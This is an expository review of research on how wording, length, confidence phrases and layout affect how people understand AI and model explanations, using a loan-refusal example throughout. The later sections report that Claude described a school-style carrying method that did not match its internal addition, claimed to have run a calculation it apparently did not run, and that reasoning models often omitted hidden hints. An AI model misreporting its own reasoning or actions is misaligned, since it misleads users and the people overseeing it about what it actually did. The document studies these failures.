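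In McCall and colleagues' first survey, between 20% and 22% of participants were definitely willing to use the technology, whichever scenario they saw, and the wording of the explanation made no significant difference. In the second survey, 80% of participants who received information said the trusted execution environment made them feel that their data was safe, against 52% of those who received none. But the information did not change people's other worries, such as who was collecting the data. A clear explanation can therefore raise people's confidence in what it explains without making them act on it, at least when they have other reasons to hesitate, which someone reading a chatbot's answer to a factual question may not have.

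AI systems should state the limits of an explanation as plainly as its conclusion. Obscure wording doesn't make it easier for readers to spot a wrong answer.

Writers usually answer the complaint about lost precision by keeping the technical term and defining it where it first appears, as in "Your credit file is thin, meaning that it has few entries or only recent ones." The applicant learns the lender's own word, which she can search for or use on the telephone, and the definition takes the loan officer only a second to read. This should suit both kinds of reader, provided the writer is selective about which terms to keep.

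It matters which terms a system explains, because explaining all of them produces something roughly like GPT-3.5's thousand-word summaries. The mcp.directory guide describes the same problem. Claude, told only to "write simply", began defining "API", a term every programmer knows, in an article for programmers. Definitions also don't help the ecologist, whose difficulty wasn't with the words.

### Coined terms in AI coding assistants

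AI coding assistants write a lot of text about their own work. They draft plans before changing a program and describe the finished change in a pull request, the page where colleagues review it before accepting it. In 2026, many readers complained that they couldn't follow this text.

On 6 July 2026 a Reddit user complained that Claude made up compound words and built undefined concepts into its plans. The post drew more than 700 upvotes and 376 comments in its first day, according to mcp.directory. The following month, technology newsletter writer Vicki Boykis wrote in Normcore Tech's *Write for people* (2026) that she could no longer read the titles and descriptions of pull requests, though she didn't think she had lost the ability to read code. Neither complaint tested comprehension, and upvotes don't show how common the problem is.

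They also mix different problems together, one of which is verbal tics. *Claudialect* (Jadhav, 2026) cites a July 2025 bug report in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, asked whether to delete some code. The user typed "Yes please", and Claude Code replied, "You're absolutely right!" The reply is irritating but easy to understand.

Many of the words Claude supposedly invented are existing terms. Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist who built a translator for the style that people call "Claudish", says in the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts* that they already exist in software engineering and other technical fields. He finds Claude's style distinctive for how often it uses these terms, how it combines them, and how much it compresses. "Footgun", for example, is old programmers' slang for a feature that makes it easy to hurt yourself, and a reader who doesn't know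 it can look it up. "IV" is a real coinage, and so in effect is "clique" where Claude means only "group", a use that one programmer complained about. A repurposed word like "clique" may be more dangerous than a new one, because a reader who already knows its ordinary meaning has no reason to look for another.

A compressed phrase can mislead readers even when they know every word in it. Suppose an assistant working on the lender's software reports that "refusal is history-gated". One reader might think that a short credit history triggers an automatic refusal, while another might think that it makes debt count for more. Only the second reading is true of this model, and a loan officer who believed the first would stop considering anyone with a short history.

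Xataka's *Ha nacido el "Claudés"*, a Spanish news report, gives an example that fails in the opposite way. Before reporting that some data is correct but badly formatted, Claude writes that "the honest form is asymmetric" (translated from the Spanish). This gives the reader more to work through but no more information. The article describes Codex, OpenAI's rival assistant, as clearer and more direct, although Deng has reportedly noticed its language becoming more like Claude's.

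Why models write like this is unsettled, and the proposed causes are all hypotheses:

- Human raters may have rewarded it. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of answers, and mcp.directory cites research in which raters favoured long and eloquent ones. A preference for length would explain padding better than it explains compression, however.
- Private shorthand may leak into the final text. A Reddit user suggested this after Claude described itself as, in effect, talking to itself. A model's account of its own workings is poor evidence, for the reasons given in the first section.
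- The terms may come from technical documentation. In *Chat not using inclusive language* (2026), a thread on the support forum of the code editor Cursor, a reply gives this reason for "sanity check", a standard phrase that a user had objected to.
- The model may simply know too many vocabularies. Deng points out that Claude can draw on precise terms from many communities at once, as no individual could. Each term may be the right one somewhere, but few readers belong to all of those communities.

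These could all be true at once. Jadhav thinks the phrases come from training and that only a new model will change them. mcp.directory is more hopeful about written instructions, but its experience with a list of banned words partly supports Jadhav's view. When the list banned "blast radius" (how much a change could break), Claude wrote "impact surface" instead. mcp.directory got better results by requiring a definition for any term the reader might not know. This is an anecdote from a site that offers add-ons, but the reasoning is sound, because a model can always find another synonym for a banned word.

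Some users have decided to learn the dialect instead. Deng says this saves repeatedly asking the assistant to explain itself, and he now catches himself calling things "byte-identical". Xataka repeats a story about a start-up founder who was considering asking job candidates to translate a paragraph of Claudish. Learning the dialect may help a programmer who reads this prose all day, but not a colleague who opens the plan once, six months later, and finds "IV" on every page.

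## Everyday words that claim too much

AI explanations are full of everyday words like "because", since people use them to explain their own decisions. A reader who doesn't recognize an abbreviation like "IV" can ask what it means, but is unlikely to ask what "because" means. If the writer meant something weaker than the usual sense, neither the writer nor the reader finds out about the misunderstanding.

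### "Because" and "due to"

Suppose the lender refuses everyone whose estimated risk is above 40%, and writes that it refused the applicant because of her debt. This is a fair summary of the chart, where debt has the longest bar. She pays off everything she owes, expecting her estimate to fall by 22 points to 40%. But her new estimate is 44%, so the lender refuses her again.

The 22 points reflect a pattern the model learned from this lender's records, where people with a short credit history and no debt defaulted more often than people with a short history and a modest loan. The points don't measure the effect of owing nothing, and she might have done better to pay off only half of her debt.

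Her brother, who has the same debt and income but a long credit history, got an estimate of 35% and a loan. So a longer history alone would have reversed the decision, even though the bar for credit history is shorter than the bar for debt. People use "because" and "due to" both for a factor that pushed the estimate up and for a factor whose removal would have changed the decision. An applicant deciding what to do next needs to know what would have changed the decision.

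The lender could say that directly: "If you had owed half as much, we would have approved your loan." Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, compared counterfactual explanations with "because" explanations in an experiment with 127 volunteers. An invented app called SafeLimit judged whether people were over the legal alcohol limit for driving, using their gender and weight, how much they had drunk and over how long, and whether they had eaten. Some participants read that John was over the limit because he drank 5 units. Others read that he would have been under it if he had drunk 3, and a control group read only that he was over. Everyone then predicted the app's verdicts on new people, without any explanations.

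The counterfactual group predicted better than the control group but no better than the "because" group, though they were more satisfied with their explanations than the "because" group and trusted them more. But SafeLimit used a standard formula for blood alcohol, so the amount John drank affected both his blood alcohol and the app's verdict. Confusing the two would not have made a participant's predictions less accurate.

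*Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022) included factors for which that confusion does matter. Tešić and Hahn asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. The nine factors ranged from his education to whether he owned an office plant. One group considered the factors with no mention of AI. A second group learned that an AI system used them to predict salaries and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. The third group learned this too, and also read an explanation for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant.

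People who read the explanations were more willing to recommend that Tom act on the factors. Yet they didn't rate the factors as significantly better predictors of salary than people who saw only the prediction did. The explanations seem to have changed their view of what would work, and not of what goes along with what. (There were only about 30 people in each group, so a small difference in the ratings could have gone unnoticed.)

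It was a reasonable mistake. Someone looking for ways to help Tom who receives a sentence about office plants will assume the sentence is relevant. A refused applicant is in much the same position. In a second experiment, the effect weakened when Tešić and Hahn pointed out that AI systems capture correlations and not necessarily causes.

A counterfactual explanation shows what the model would have done with different inputs, but not what will happen if the reader acts on it. For example, paying off a loan might close an applicant's oldest account and so shorten her credit history as the model measures it.

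### "Important"

"Debt was the most important factor" can mean at least three things:

- Debt moved this applicant's estimate more than any other input did.
- Debt moves the model's estimates the most, on average, across all applicants.
- Debt makes people fail to repay.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. Suppose one applicant in 200 at another bank has been bankrupt, and a bankruptcy adds 40 points to the estimate. Bankruptcy may matter more than anything else for that applicant, but averaged over everyone, it moves the estimate by about 0.4 points and comes near the bottom of the list. One of Tešić and Hahn's factors was whether Tom rented a penthouse. A model could rely heavily on that to predict salaries, even though renting a penthouse would be a bad way to try to get a raise.

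SHAP values are meant for the narrowest of these claims, about one applicant's estimate. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that they often don't deserve the word "importance" even there. One of their examples is a model with a single input:

$$f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$$

Across the population, $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1, and the average score is 0. A person with $x = 1$ scores 2, so the SHAP value of her input is +2. She sees that her $x$ is above average and that it helped her, so she raises it to 2, hoping for a better score. Her score falls to 1, because her earlier score of 2 was the highest the model can give.

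Another example is a model that multiplies its inputs together. If the inputs are independent and each averages zero, SHAP divides the output equally among them, whatever their values. For a person with inputs of 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and SHAP assigns 0.5 to each input, although the 10 is a hundred times as far from the average as the 0.1.

The ranking can also change even if the model's behaviour stays the same. Kumar and colleagues show this algebraically for a dataset that contains the same information twice, and their formulas apply to the loan example. Suppose the lender's file records the applicant's debt in both dollars and euros, either figure can be calculated from the other, and the model's outputs are unchanged.

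| | Debt recorded once | Debt recorded twice |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | 22 | 10.3 and 10.3 |
| Credit history | 14 | 15.3 |
| Income | −4 | −4 |

The contributions still add up to 32 points, but credit history now has the longest bar, so a letter based on this chart would give it as the main reason. Credit history adds 18 points when it comes after the debt in SHAP's orderings and only 10 when it comes before. Its contribution grows because, with two debt entries, it comes after at least one of them more often.

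Under the same rule, an input can get a bar even if the model ignores it, as long as it helps someone guess an input the model does use. A postcode might get one because it hints at income. Some researchers welcome this, since it can expose a stand-in for a characteristic the lender isn't allowed to use. Others find it paradoxical to credit an input that has no effect on the output. Both positions are defensible, but they use "important" differently, and a reader can't tell from the chart which meaning its maker intended.

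The word "importance" works best for models that add up their inputs. Kumar and colleagues show that if the inputs are also independent, an input's SHAP value is its weight in the model times its distance from the average. That is close to what most people would mean by importance. These conditions exclude the cases above, where inputs interact or overlap or where more is not always better.

Experts misread the word too. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood what a SHAP analysis represents but still relied on it to judge whether a model was ready for use. At another company, managers called a model useful once they saw a list of important features that matched their intuitions about the business. When some features didn't match, a data scientist reassured them that models use complicated mathematics to find things people may not know, a reply that would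 have kept any list from counting against the model.

### "Looked at", "decided" and "AI"

Suppose the letter says, "Our AI looked at your income and decided that the risk was too high." The model did use her income, but her income lowered the estimated risk by 4 points. Since the letter mentions income next to a refusal, she will probably assume that it counted against her. "Decided" is also wrong. The model estimated the risk at 62%, and a person at the lender set the limit at 40%. With a limit of 65%, the same estimate would have got her the loan.

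Critics of such wording usually worry more broadly that human-like words make people overestimate AI or trust it too much. The experimental evidence for this is mixed.

A system's name affects first impressions. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) gave each of 397 people one of ten names, with no other information, and asked what they associated with it. The name accounted for 44% of the variation in how familiar the system seemed, 18% in how capable and 14% in how human-like. People rated "artificial intelligence" as more human-like than most of the other names, and as more capable than an "algorithm" but not more than a "computer program". Yet the name had no significant effect when people judged whether the system would do better than a human at thirteen tasks, such as forecasting the weather or diagnosing mental illness.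 Langer and colleagues suspect that the comparison made people think of every system simply as "not a human".

In their second experiment, 622 people read about an employee called Chris. Either a human manager or a system assigned him maintenance work or evaluated his performance, and the system was given one of six names. Overall, people found an "algorithm" fairer than "artificial intelligence" and trusted it more. When the task was assigning work, they trusted both less than the manager, but their trust in a "computer program" wasn't significantly lower than in the manager. The name made no difference to how just people rated the procedure on a seven-question measure. No name was rated best for both tasks. "Sophisticated statistical model" got the most favourable ratings of the six for evaluating Chris and the least favourable for assigning his work.

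Participants knew almost nothing about these systems except the name, so the name had more influence than it would have in a longer text. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 718 American adults read one of two versions of a seven- or eight-page text about language models or recommendation systems. Some read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, whether safety testing works, and whether it is good for society.

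Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect, and so can provide evidence of no effect rather than just failing to find one. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured little or no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, it favoured no effect on seven measures, was inconclusive on five, and weakly favoured an effect on one (whether AI will match human teachers).

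Another 97 people read articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI, and their view of its effect on society became markedly less positive. So a single reading can change opinions, and inattention alone doesn't explain the null result. But that result doesn't rule out small effects that build up over years of reading descriptions of machines as thinking.

The critics' broad worry therefore has little support so far, at least when people read such wording only once. Even the ranking of who is to blame for harm stayed much the same, though one would expect "decided" to matter there. But Hou and colleagues measured opinions about AI in general. They didn't test whether someone who reads that a model "looked at" her income comes away with a false belief about her own case, which would require comprehension questions.

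### How a language model explained its addition

Human vocabulary can do more harm when it describes a whole process that didn't take place. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines part of the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. Two paths ran in parallel. One produced a rough total near 92, and the other determined the last digit, 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

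That reply gives a reader good reason to believe that the answer is 95, but it is a poor account of how the system got it. She is unlikely to notice this, because she can check that every step is correct. She has also carried a 1 many times herself, so the words remind her of a method she knows works.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by simulating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without any such guide. A more accurate explanation could still have been in plain English. As far as the researchers could see, "It's about 92 and it ends in 5, so it's 95" is much closer to what happened than the model's explanation. They could see only part of the computation, though, and their tools may have distorted some of what they saw.

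Some computations would be much harder to put into everyday words. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three other language models represent numbers as points on a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. They propose that these models add by rotating along the helix, much like adding hours by turning the hand of a clock.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) gives a more general reason to expect such mismatches. A language model spreads its computation over many parts that work at the same time, whereas a written account has to proceed one step after another. Models can also reach the same conclusion by several internal routes. This is awkward for "because", since the model might have given the same answer without the route that its explanation names. (Most of the evidence comes from smaller models.)

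A model's explanations can still be useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that they improved predictions of what a model would do, as did the step-by-step reasoning that models write before answering. But an explanation can help with prediction and still be wrong about the process. In the addition example, someone who believes that the model carries digits will correctly predict the answer 95. She is more likely to go wrong if she uses the explanation to judge where the model will fail, for instance by assuming that a method that works for two digits must work for twenty.

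Training might make a model's explanations match its computation more closely. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes an attempt to penalise inconsistent reasoning during training, which only partly succeeded, and reports that models trained to reason still left out hidden hints in roughly 40% of test cases. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) takes a more direct approach and trains models to describe their own internal mechanisms. Its main hypothesis is that a model can do this better than another model could because it has access to its own internals.

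### When the short word is good enough

The case for these words is that they are short and that readers ask for causes. Warren and colleagues cite research in which people who thought back over an imagined bad event came up with twice as many causal explanations as counterfactual thoughts. They also cite an eye-tracking study in which people who heard a causal statement looked at a single picture, while people who heard a counterfactual looked at several, as if considering more than one possibility. "Because" takes readers less effort, and SafeLimit's users predicted just as well with it as with counterfactuals.

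That defence holds if the change the reader is likely to try would have altered the outcome. "Because you have only recently started borrowing" passes this test, since the obvious response is to wait, and a longer history would have got the applicant the loan. "Because of your debt" fails it unless the lender adds a warning. A loan officer can use "because" more loosely in conversation, since she can correct a misreading when she hears it.

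"Important" is harder to defend, because a more exact wording is only a few words longer. "Your debt raised the estimate by 22 points compared with the average applicant" rules out two of the three meanings.

A human-like verb is acceptable when someone has checked what it implies. Anthropic says Claude "plans" its rhymes, and the researchers tested this with a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". They found the concept "rabbit" already active inside the model before the second line began. When they suppressed it, the second line ended in "habit" instead, and when they inserted the concept "green", it ended in "green". A word that is present in advance and steers the rest of the line is most of what people mean by a plan. The verb "calculated" failed a similar check. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude claimed to have run a calculation, but the researchers found no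 sign of one.

Vague words for quantities are the easiest to defend. Reiter quotes an oil company's report on whether to drill a well, in which a test produced "only minor amounts of water". The engineers who read it knew roughly how much that was, and the exact amount didn't matter because a small amount of water would not have changed the decision to drill. Reiter argues that people naturally think in such terms and will find them easier than numbers, but warns that a reader may interpret a vague word in a way the writer didn't expect.

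Both conditions matter in the loan example. "High debt" is clear to an officer who sees hundreds of applications, but the applicant may compare her debt with her friends' debts or her own salary and conclude that the lender has made a mistake. "Your income helped slightly" is fine for her, since without those 4 points her estimate would have been 66% and the lender would still have refused her. The same 4 points kept another applicant, at 38%, under the limit, and "slightly" would hide from him that his income got him the loan.

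## How much detail to give, and at what length

People who ask for "more detail" may want more factors, a more precise description of each factor, or simply more words, and a writer can change each of these separately. For example, replacing "slightly" with "by 4 points" in a letter makes the explanation more detailed but adds only two words.

The lender could tell the refused applicant, "High debt and a short credit history raised your estimated risk." It could also write, "Debt added 22 points to your risk, and credit history 14." Both sentences have eleven words and name the same two factors, but the second is more precise. Or it could write, "After a careful review of all the information in your application, our model's estimate of your risk was higher because of your high debt and your short credit history." This version has 29 words but gives no more information about the decision than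 the first. Experiments on "detail" often change more than one of length, precision and number of factors at once, which makes their results easy to misread.

### Soundness and completeness

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013), by Todd Kulesza and colleagues, distinguishes two ways an explanation can fall short of the system it describes. Soundness is how truthful the explanation is about the parts of the system it covers, and completeness is how much of the system it covers.

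A letter saying only that debt counts for more when a credit history is short would be sound, because that is true of the lender's model, but far from complete. The SHAP chart is more complete because it has a bar for every input, but it is less sound than it looks because its bar for debt is only an average. Both problems make an explanation less faithful. An unsound statement gives the reader a false belief directly, while an incomplete explanation leaves a gap that she may fill with a false belief of her own.

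Kulesza and colleagues varied both properties in explanations of a music recommender. Completeness did more than soundness for people's mental models, meaning their ideas of how the system worked. When soundness was very low, people found the explanations more mentally demanding and lost trust in them. This is surprising if one expects a simplified story to be easier. Perhaps people noticed recommendations that didn't fit the story and had to puzzle over them. A loan applicant sees only one of the model's outputs, so she would have less chance to notice. (It was also a small study.)

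### How many factors to show

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether it helps to show people every factor a model uses and how it combines them. In a series of experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model that used either two or eight features, and they saw either its workings or only its output. The models behaved identically, so only the presentation differed.

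People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were better at predicting its outputs, but they were no more likely to follow it when doing so would have helped. People who could see a model's workings were also worse at noticing and correcting for its large mistakes.

The researchers tentatively attribute this to information overload. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) cites the same work as a case of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. The difference matters to designers because overload is a reason to show less, but deference might persist however little is shown. Overload seems the better explanation, because the people who saw only the output could also have deferred to the machine, yet they caught more of its mistakes.

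A loan officer could run into the same trouble. Suppose the lender has recorded someone else's debt under the applicant's name. An officer who sees only "62%" might look through the file to see why the estimate is so high, and find a debt that makes no sense for the applicant. An officer with the full chart might spend that time checking that the bars add up, find that they do, and miss the error.

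Counting factors is also a crude way to judge how hard an explanation is to read. In experiments published in 2018 and 2019, Menaka Narayanan, Isaac Lage and colleagues had people work through sets of if-then rules. They varied how long the rules were, how often conditions were repeated, and how many new concepts the rules introduced, such as a name for a combination of conditions. New concepts slowed people down the most, and repeated conditions made the least difference.

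A letter explaining a credit decision could define "credit strain" as high debt together with a short credit history, then use that term throughout. It would contain fewer items than a letter that named both factors every time, but it might be slower to read because the reader would have to remember what the term meant. Coding assistants that shorten their text by coining terms create the same problem, and they usually don't define the terms.

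### Mental effort and expertise

Cognitive load is the demand a task makes on working memory, which can hold only a few items at once. What counts as one item depends on the person. A loan officer recognizes "heavy debt on a thin file" as a single familiar pattern, while an applicant has to keep in mind the debt, the credit history and how each affects the other.

Help for novices can hinder experts. Educational psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect. A worked solution spares a novice the search for each step. An expert already remembers the steps, but she still has the extra work of reading the text and checking it against what she knows, in case it contains something new.

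Evidence of a full reversal with AI explanations is harder to find. Kraft and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians gained the most from AI explanations, while experienced ones gained no significant benefit. This is a reason not to impose long explanations on experts, but it doesn't show that explanations make experts perform worse.

Shortening an explanation can hurt weaker readers by removing steps they need. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave weaker language models part of a stronger model's reasoning and had them finish the problem. Reasoning from the more accurate models tended to help them less. The readers were AI models, so the study is only weak evidence about people.

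Overloaded readers may stop following an explanation without noticing. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people evaluated answers from several language models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and failed to catch well-written wrong answers. The researchers also changed the evaluation forms between rounds, so density may not be the only cause.

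### Longer answers seem more reliable

Length is one such surface cue. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied the length of explanations separately from how sure they sounded. In the main experiments, 179 Americans each saw answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Most got multiple-choice questions from academic and professional exams, chosen partly because people without training could rarely answer them. The rest got trivia questions.

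Each explanation opened with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure of its answer, and came in one of three lengths. The researchers gave the model no instruction about length for the long version and told it to use as few words as possible for the short one. The shortest version had no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]."

| Model and questions | People | Long (median words) | Short (median words) | No reasons (median words) |
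|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 60 | 115 | 34 | 9 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 60 | 64 | 24 | 9 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 59 | 95 | 24 | 9 |

People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and more confident again when the explanation was long. The Bayes factor was 25 for long against short, and over 100 for short against no reasons. (These figures give the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect.)

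Longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this by the chance that a person rated a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, where guessing would score 0.5. The Bayes factor of 0.23 is moderate evidence that length made no difference to this score.

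The researchers assigned "I am sure" and "I am not sure" without regard to whether the model had reason to be sure, so anyone who took these statements seriously would have rated many answers wrongly, whatever the length. This could have made the task unfairly hard, but another 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations, without the added statements, and scored only about 0.59 to 0.60. The probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers scored 0.75 to 0.78. The models therefore had information about which answers were likely to be wrong, and most of it did not reach the reader.

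People who thought they knew a subject were not noticeably better at this. With GPT-3.5, those who rated their own knowledge of a topic above 50% scored 0.60, and the others scored 0.58.

Steyvers and colleagues suspect that length alone was convincing because people read the explanations shallowly and took their length as a hint that the answer was right. That habit makes sense with people, since someone who can say a lot about a question often knows more about it. It fails with a language model, which can write a hundred words about any answer, including one it gave a low probability.

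### Changing how sure the answer sounds

The statement of confidence also had a strong effect. People's confidence dropped when the explanation opened with "somewhat sure" instead of "sure", and dropped further with "not sure". Each comparison had a Bayes factor above 100. This result is more encouraging than the one for length, because a system could make its statements of confidence informative.

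Steyvers and colleagues simulated a system that matches its wording to the model's confidence. They set two cut-offs on the probability that the model assigned to its answer, and kept only the ratings from cases where the explanation's wording matched that probability, with "not sure" for low probabilities and "sure" for high ones. In this subset, people's confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy than with ordinary explanations, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Nobody used such a system, so people might start to ignore the phrases after seeing them repeatedly.

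Matching the wording to the model's probability helped people judge the model's answers, but in the multiple-choice experiments it did not make their own picks more accurate. Overall, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Someone who learns that answer A is doubtful still has to choose among B, C and D. In practice, they could look up the answer or ask a colleague, but the experiment did not allow for this.

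Asking a model to sound unsure can also make its explanation worse. Asked about a moving cart that hits another and sticks to it, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that both then have the same velocity. When told to say that it was not sure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. The instruction was meant to change only the tone, but the model added a false reason for doubt. A designer who wants to show uncertainty would do better to add a separate statement than to have the model rewrite its reasons.

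### Is there a best length for catching mistakes?

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, report that people caught mistakes in a model's answers most often when the answers were medium-length. They gave 24 professionals 15 logic puzzles, each with an analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion from GPT-5, and asked them to judge whether each output was correct. For seven of the puzzles, the researchers had changed the conclusion to a wrong one and left the reasoning as it was. The outputs ran from 42 to 150 words, with a median of 70.

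The estimates below come from the researchers' statistical model, except for the last column, which is the average of the two accuracies.

| Length of output | Wrong outputs caught (95% interval) | Right outputs accepted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 24.5% (12.7–42.2%) | 71.5% | 48.0% |
| Medium | 54.2% (36.2–71.3%) | 81.1% | 67.7% |
| Long | 30.7% (16.9–49.1%) | 79.5% | 55.1% |

The odds of catching a wrong output were about 3.6 times as high at medium length as at short length, and 2.7 times as high as at long length. These effects are large, and Friedman and colleagues had predicted the peak in advance, which makes it more credible. But the intervals overlap, and the design can't separate the effect of length from that of the puzzles, because the researchers sorted what the model wrote into thirds by length afterwards instead of assigning lengths. The seven wrong outputs were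 spread over three groups, so each group can have had only a few, and one puzzle with an obvious mistake could have produced the peak. Even at medium length, people did little better than chance at catching errors.

This seems to conflict with the finding that length made no difference to how well people told right answers from wrong. Some of the conflict arises because the studies label lengths differently. A typical "medium" output in Friedman and colleagues' study had around 70 words, slightly more than the median "long" explanation from PaLM 2. Their shortest output, at 42 words, was longer than the typical "short" explanation in any of Steyvers and colleagues' experiments.

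The scores are easier to compare than they look, because when people can answer only yes or no, the measure that Steyvers and colleagues used equals the average in the last column. The scores for long outputs are close, at 0.55 in one study and 0.54 in the other. The medium outputs are the exception, at 0.68.

If that peak is real, the difference between the tasks could explain it. Someone who doesn't know the capital of a country can't spot a wrong answer by reading more sentences that support it. In the logic puzzles, readers had everything they needed on the page, and the wrong conclusion contradicted the reasoning just above it. One participant wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". A very short analysis might include too little reasoning for the contradiction to show, and a long one might tire people before they reached the end. The best length would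 then depend on whether the text contains something the reader can check. This is a guess, and testing it would require the same puzzles with analyses of several lengths.

The two studies give a reason to remove words that add nothing the reader can check, like "careful review" in the lender's 29-word sentence. Such words can make the refusal more convincing, but they can't help the applicant find a mistake in it. Neither study supports a rule such as "keep it to 70 words".

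### Arranging the steps

A writer can't shorten some explanations, such as solutions to maths problems, without losing steps that the reader has to check. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) kept the reasoning the same and changed how it appeared on screen.

Their 125 participants were undergraduates at two American universities. Each checked ten solutions to school-level word problems, decided whether each solution was correct, and if not, named the step with the mistake. Nine of the ten had an inserted error, such as a slip in arithmetic, a wrong unit or a missing step. Each student saw one of four layouts:

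- Plain text gave the steps in order, as a chatbot would.
- Segmented text showed one step at a time, with buttons to move back and forth.
- Pseudo-code gave each step as a line in the style of a computer program, with buttons to run through it.
- A diagram showed quantities as boxes and joined them with lines for the operations.

Every layout except plain text also showed the problem and a summary of its key quantities in a side panel, and gave each quantity its own colour wherever it appeared.

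| Layout | Solutions judged correctly | Wrong step identified | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Segmented text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

For judging solutions, the effect sizes compared with plain text were 0.32 for segmented text, 0.38 for pseudo-code and 0.51 for the diagram, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that everyone in one group beat everyone in the other. The three interactive layouts did not differ significantly from one another, and no two layouts differed significantly in time.

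The accuracy figures could mislead, because nine in ten solutions were wrong. A student who rejected every solution without reading it would have scored 90%, higher than any of the groups. A layout could therefore raise the score just by making people more suspicious. The figures for finding the wrong step are better evidence, since suspicion alone isn't enough to identify it. The diagram's advantage on that measure was 19 percentage points. But each student saw only one correct solution, so the study provides very little evidence about whether the new layouts led people to reject good reasoning.

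The paper also reports the same test statistic for accuracy, time and finding the step, which is almost certainly a mistake. In the separate comparisons with plain text, all three interactive layouts still did better on accuracy and on finding the step.

The interactive layouts shared so many features that the study can't show which ones helped. The summary alone might account for much of the benefit, since it saved people from searching the problem for a number. Reading one step at a time can't be the whole explanation, because the pseudo-code layout showed its lines differently and did about as well as the segmented text. The study does establish that a reader's trouble with a long explanation may come from its arrangement. Shortening these solutions by cutting a step would have made the errors harder to find.

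For the loan officer, the equivalent would be to put each number in the chart beside the file entry it came from. If the debt figure appears next to the loan agreement, she can see at once that the agreement has someone else's name on it.

### What an explanation leaves out

Readers tend to fill the gaps in an explanation without noticing, and understanding it well may even make this worse. Someone who has followed everything on the page has no obvious reason to think that anything is missing. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, list what common kinds of explanation convey and what they leave open. The rows below are a selection:

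| Explanation | What it conveys | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | How much each feature contributed to one prediction | How features affect each other, and which matter most overall |
| Counterfactual | What change would alter one prediction | How that change would affect other predictions |
| Overall feature importance | Which features matter most across all predictions | Which mattered in this case |
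| Simplified rules | Roughly how the model behaves overall | How closely the rules match the model |
| Nearest neighbours | Which training cases most resemble this one | Patterns across the whole model |

One remedy is a disclaimer, such as a note that the explanation applies only to this patient. Xuan and colleagues doubt that disclaimers are enough, because an explanation omits too much to list without overwhelming the reader, and a warning that information is missing doesn't supply it. They propose pairing explanations instead, so that each answers the question that the other is likely to make people get wrong.

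In their example, a model predicts a patient's risk of a heart attack, and a feature attribution shows cholesterol as the biggest contributor. The patient may conclude that lowering his cholesterol would be enough. A counterfactual adds that the model would give a lower risk if he reduced his blood pressure and exercised more. By itself, the counterfactual could mislead him in another way. User studies that Xuan and colleagues cite found that lay people read counterfactuals as a guide to which features matter most, so he might decide that cholesterol hardly counts. With both explanations, he is less likely to make either mistake. (He could still confuse what would change the model's prediction with what would protect his heart.)

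Not every pair works. Xuan and colleagues want the added explanation to contain something new, perhaps at a different level of generality, without repeating much of the original. But the two also need enough in common for a reader to connect them. A counterfactual about one patient and a ranking of features across all patients have too little in common. A counterfactual and a set of decision rules have too much, since both are about which values lead to which outcome. They express the new information in a second explanation $Y$, given a first explanation $X$, as

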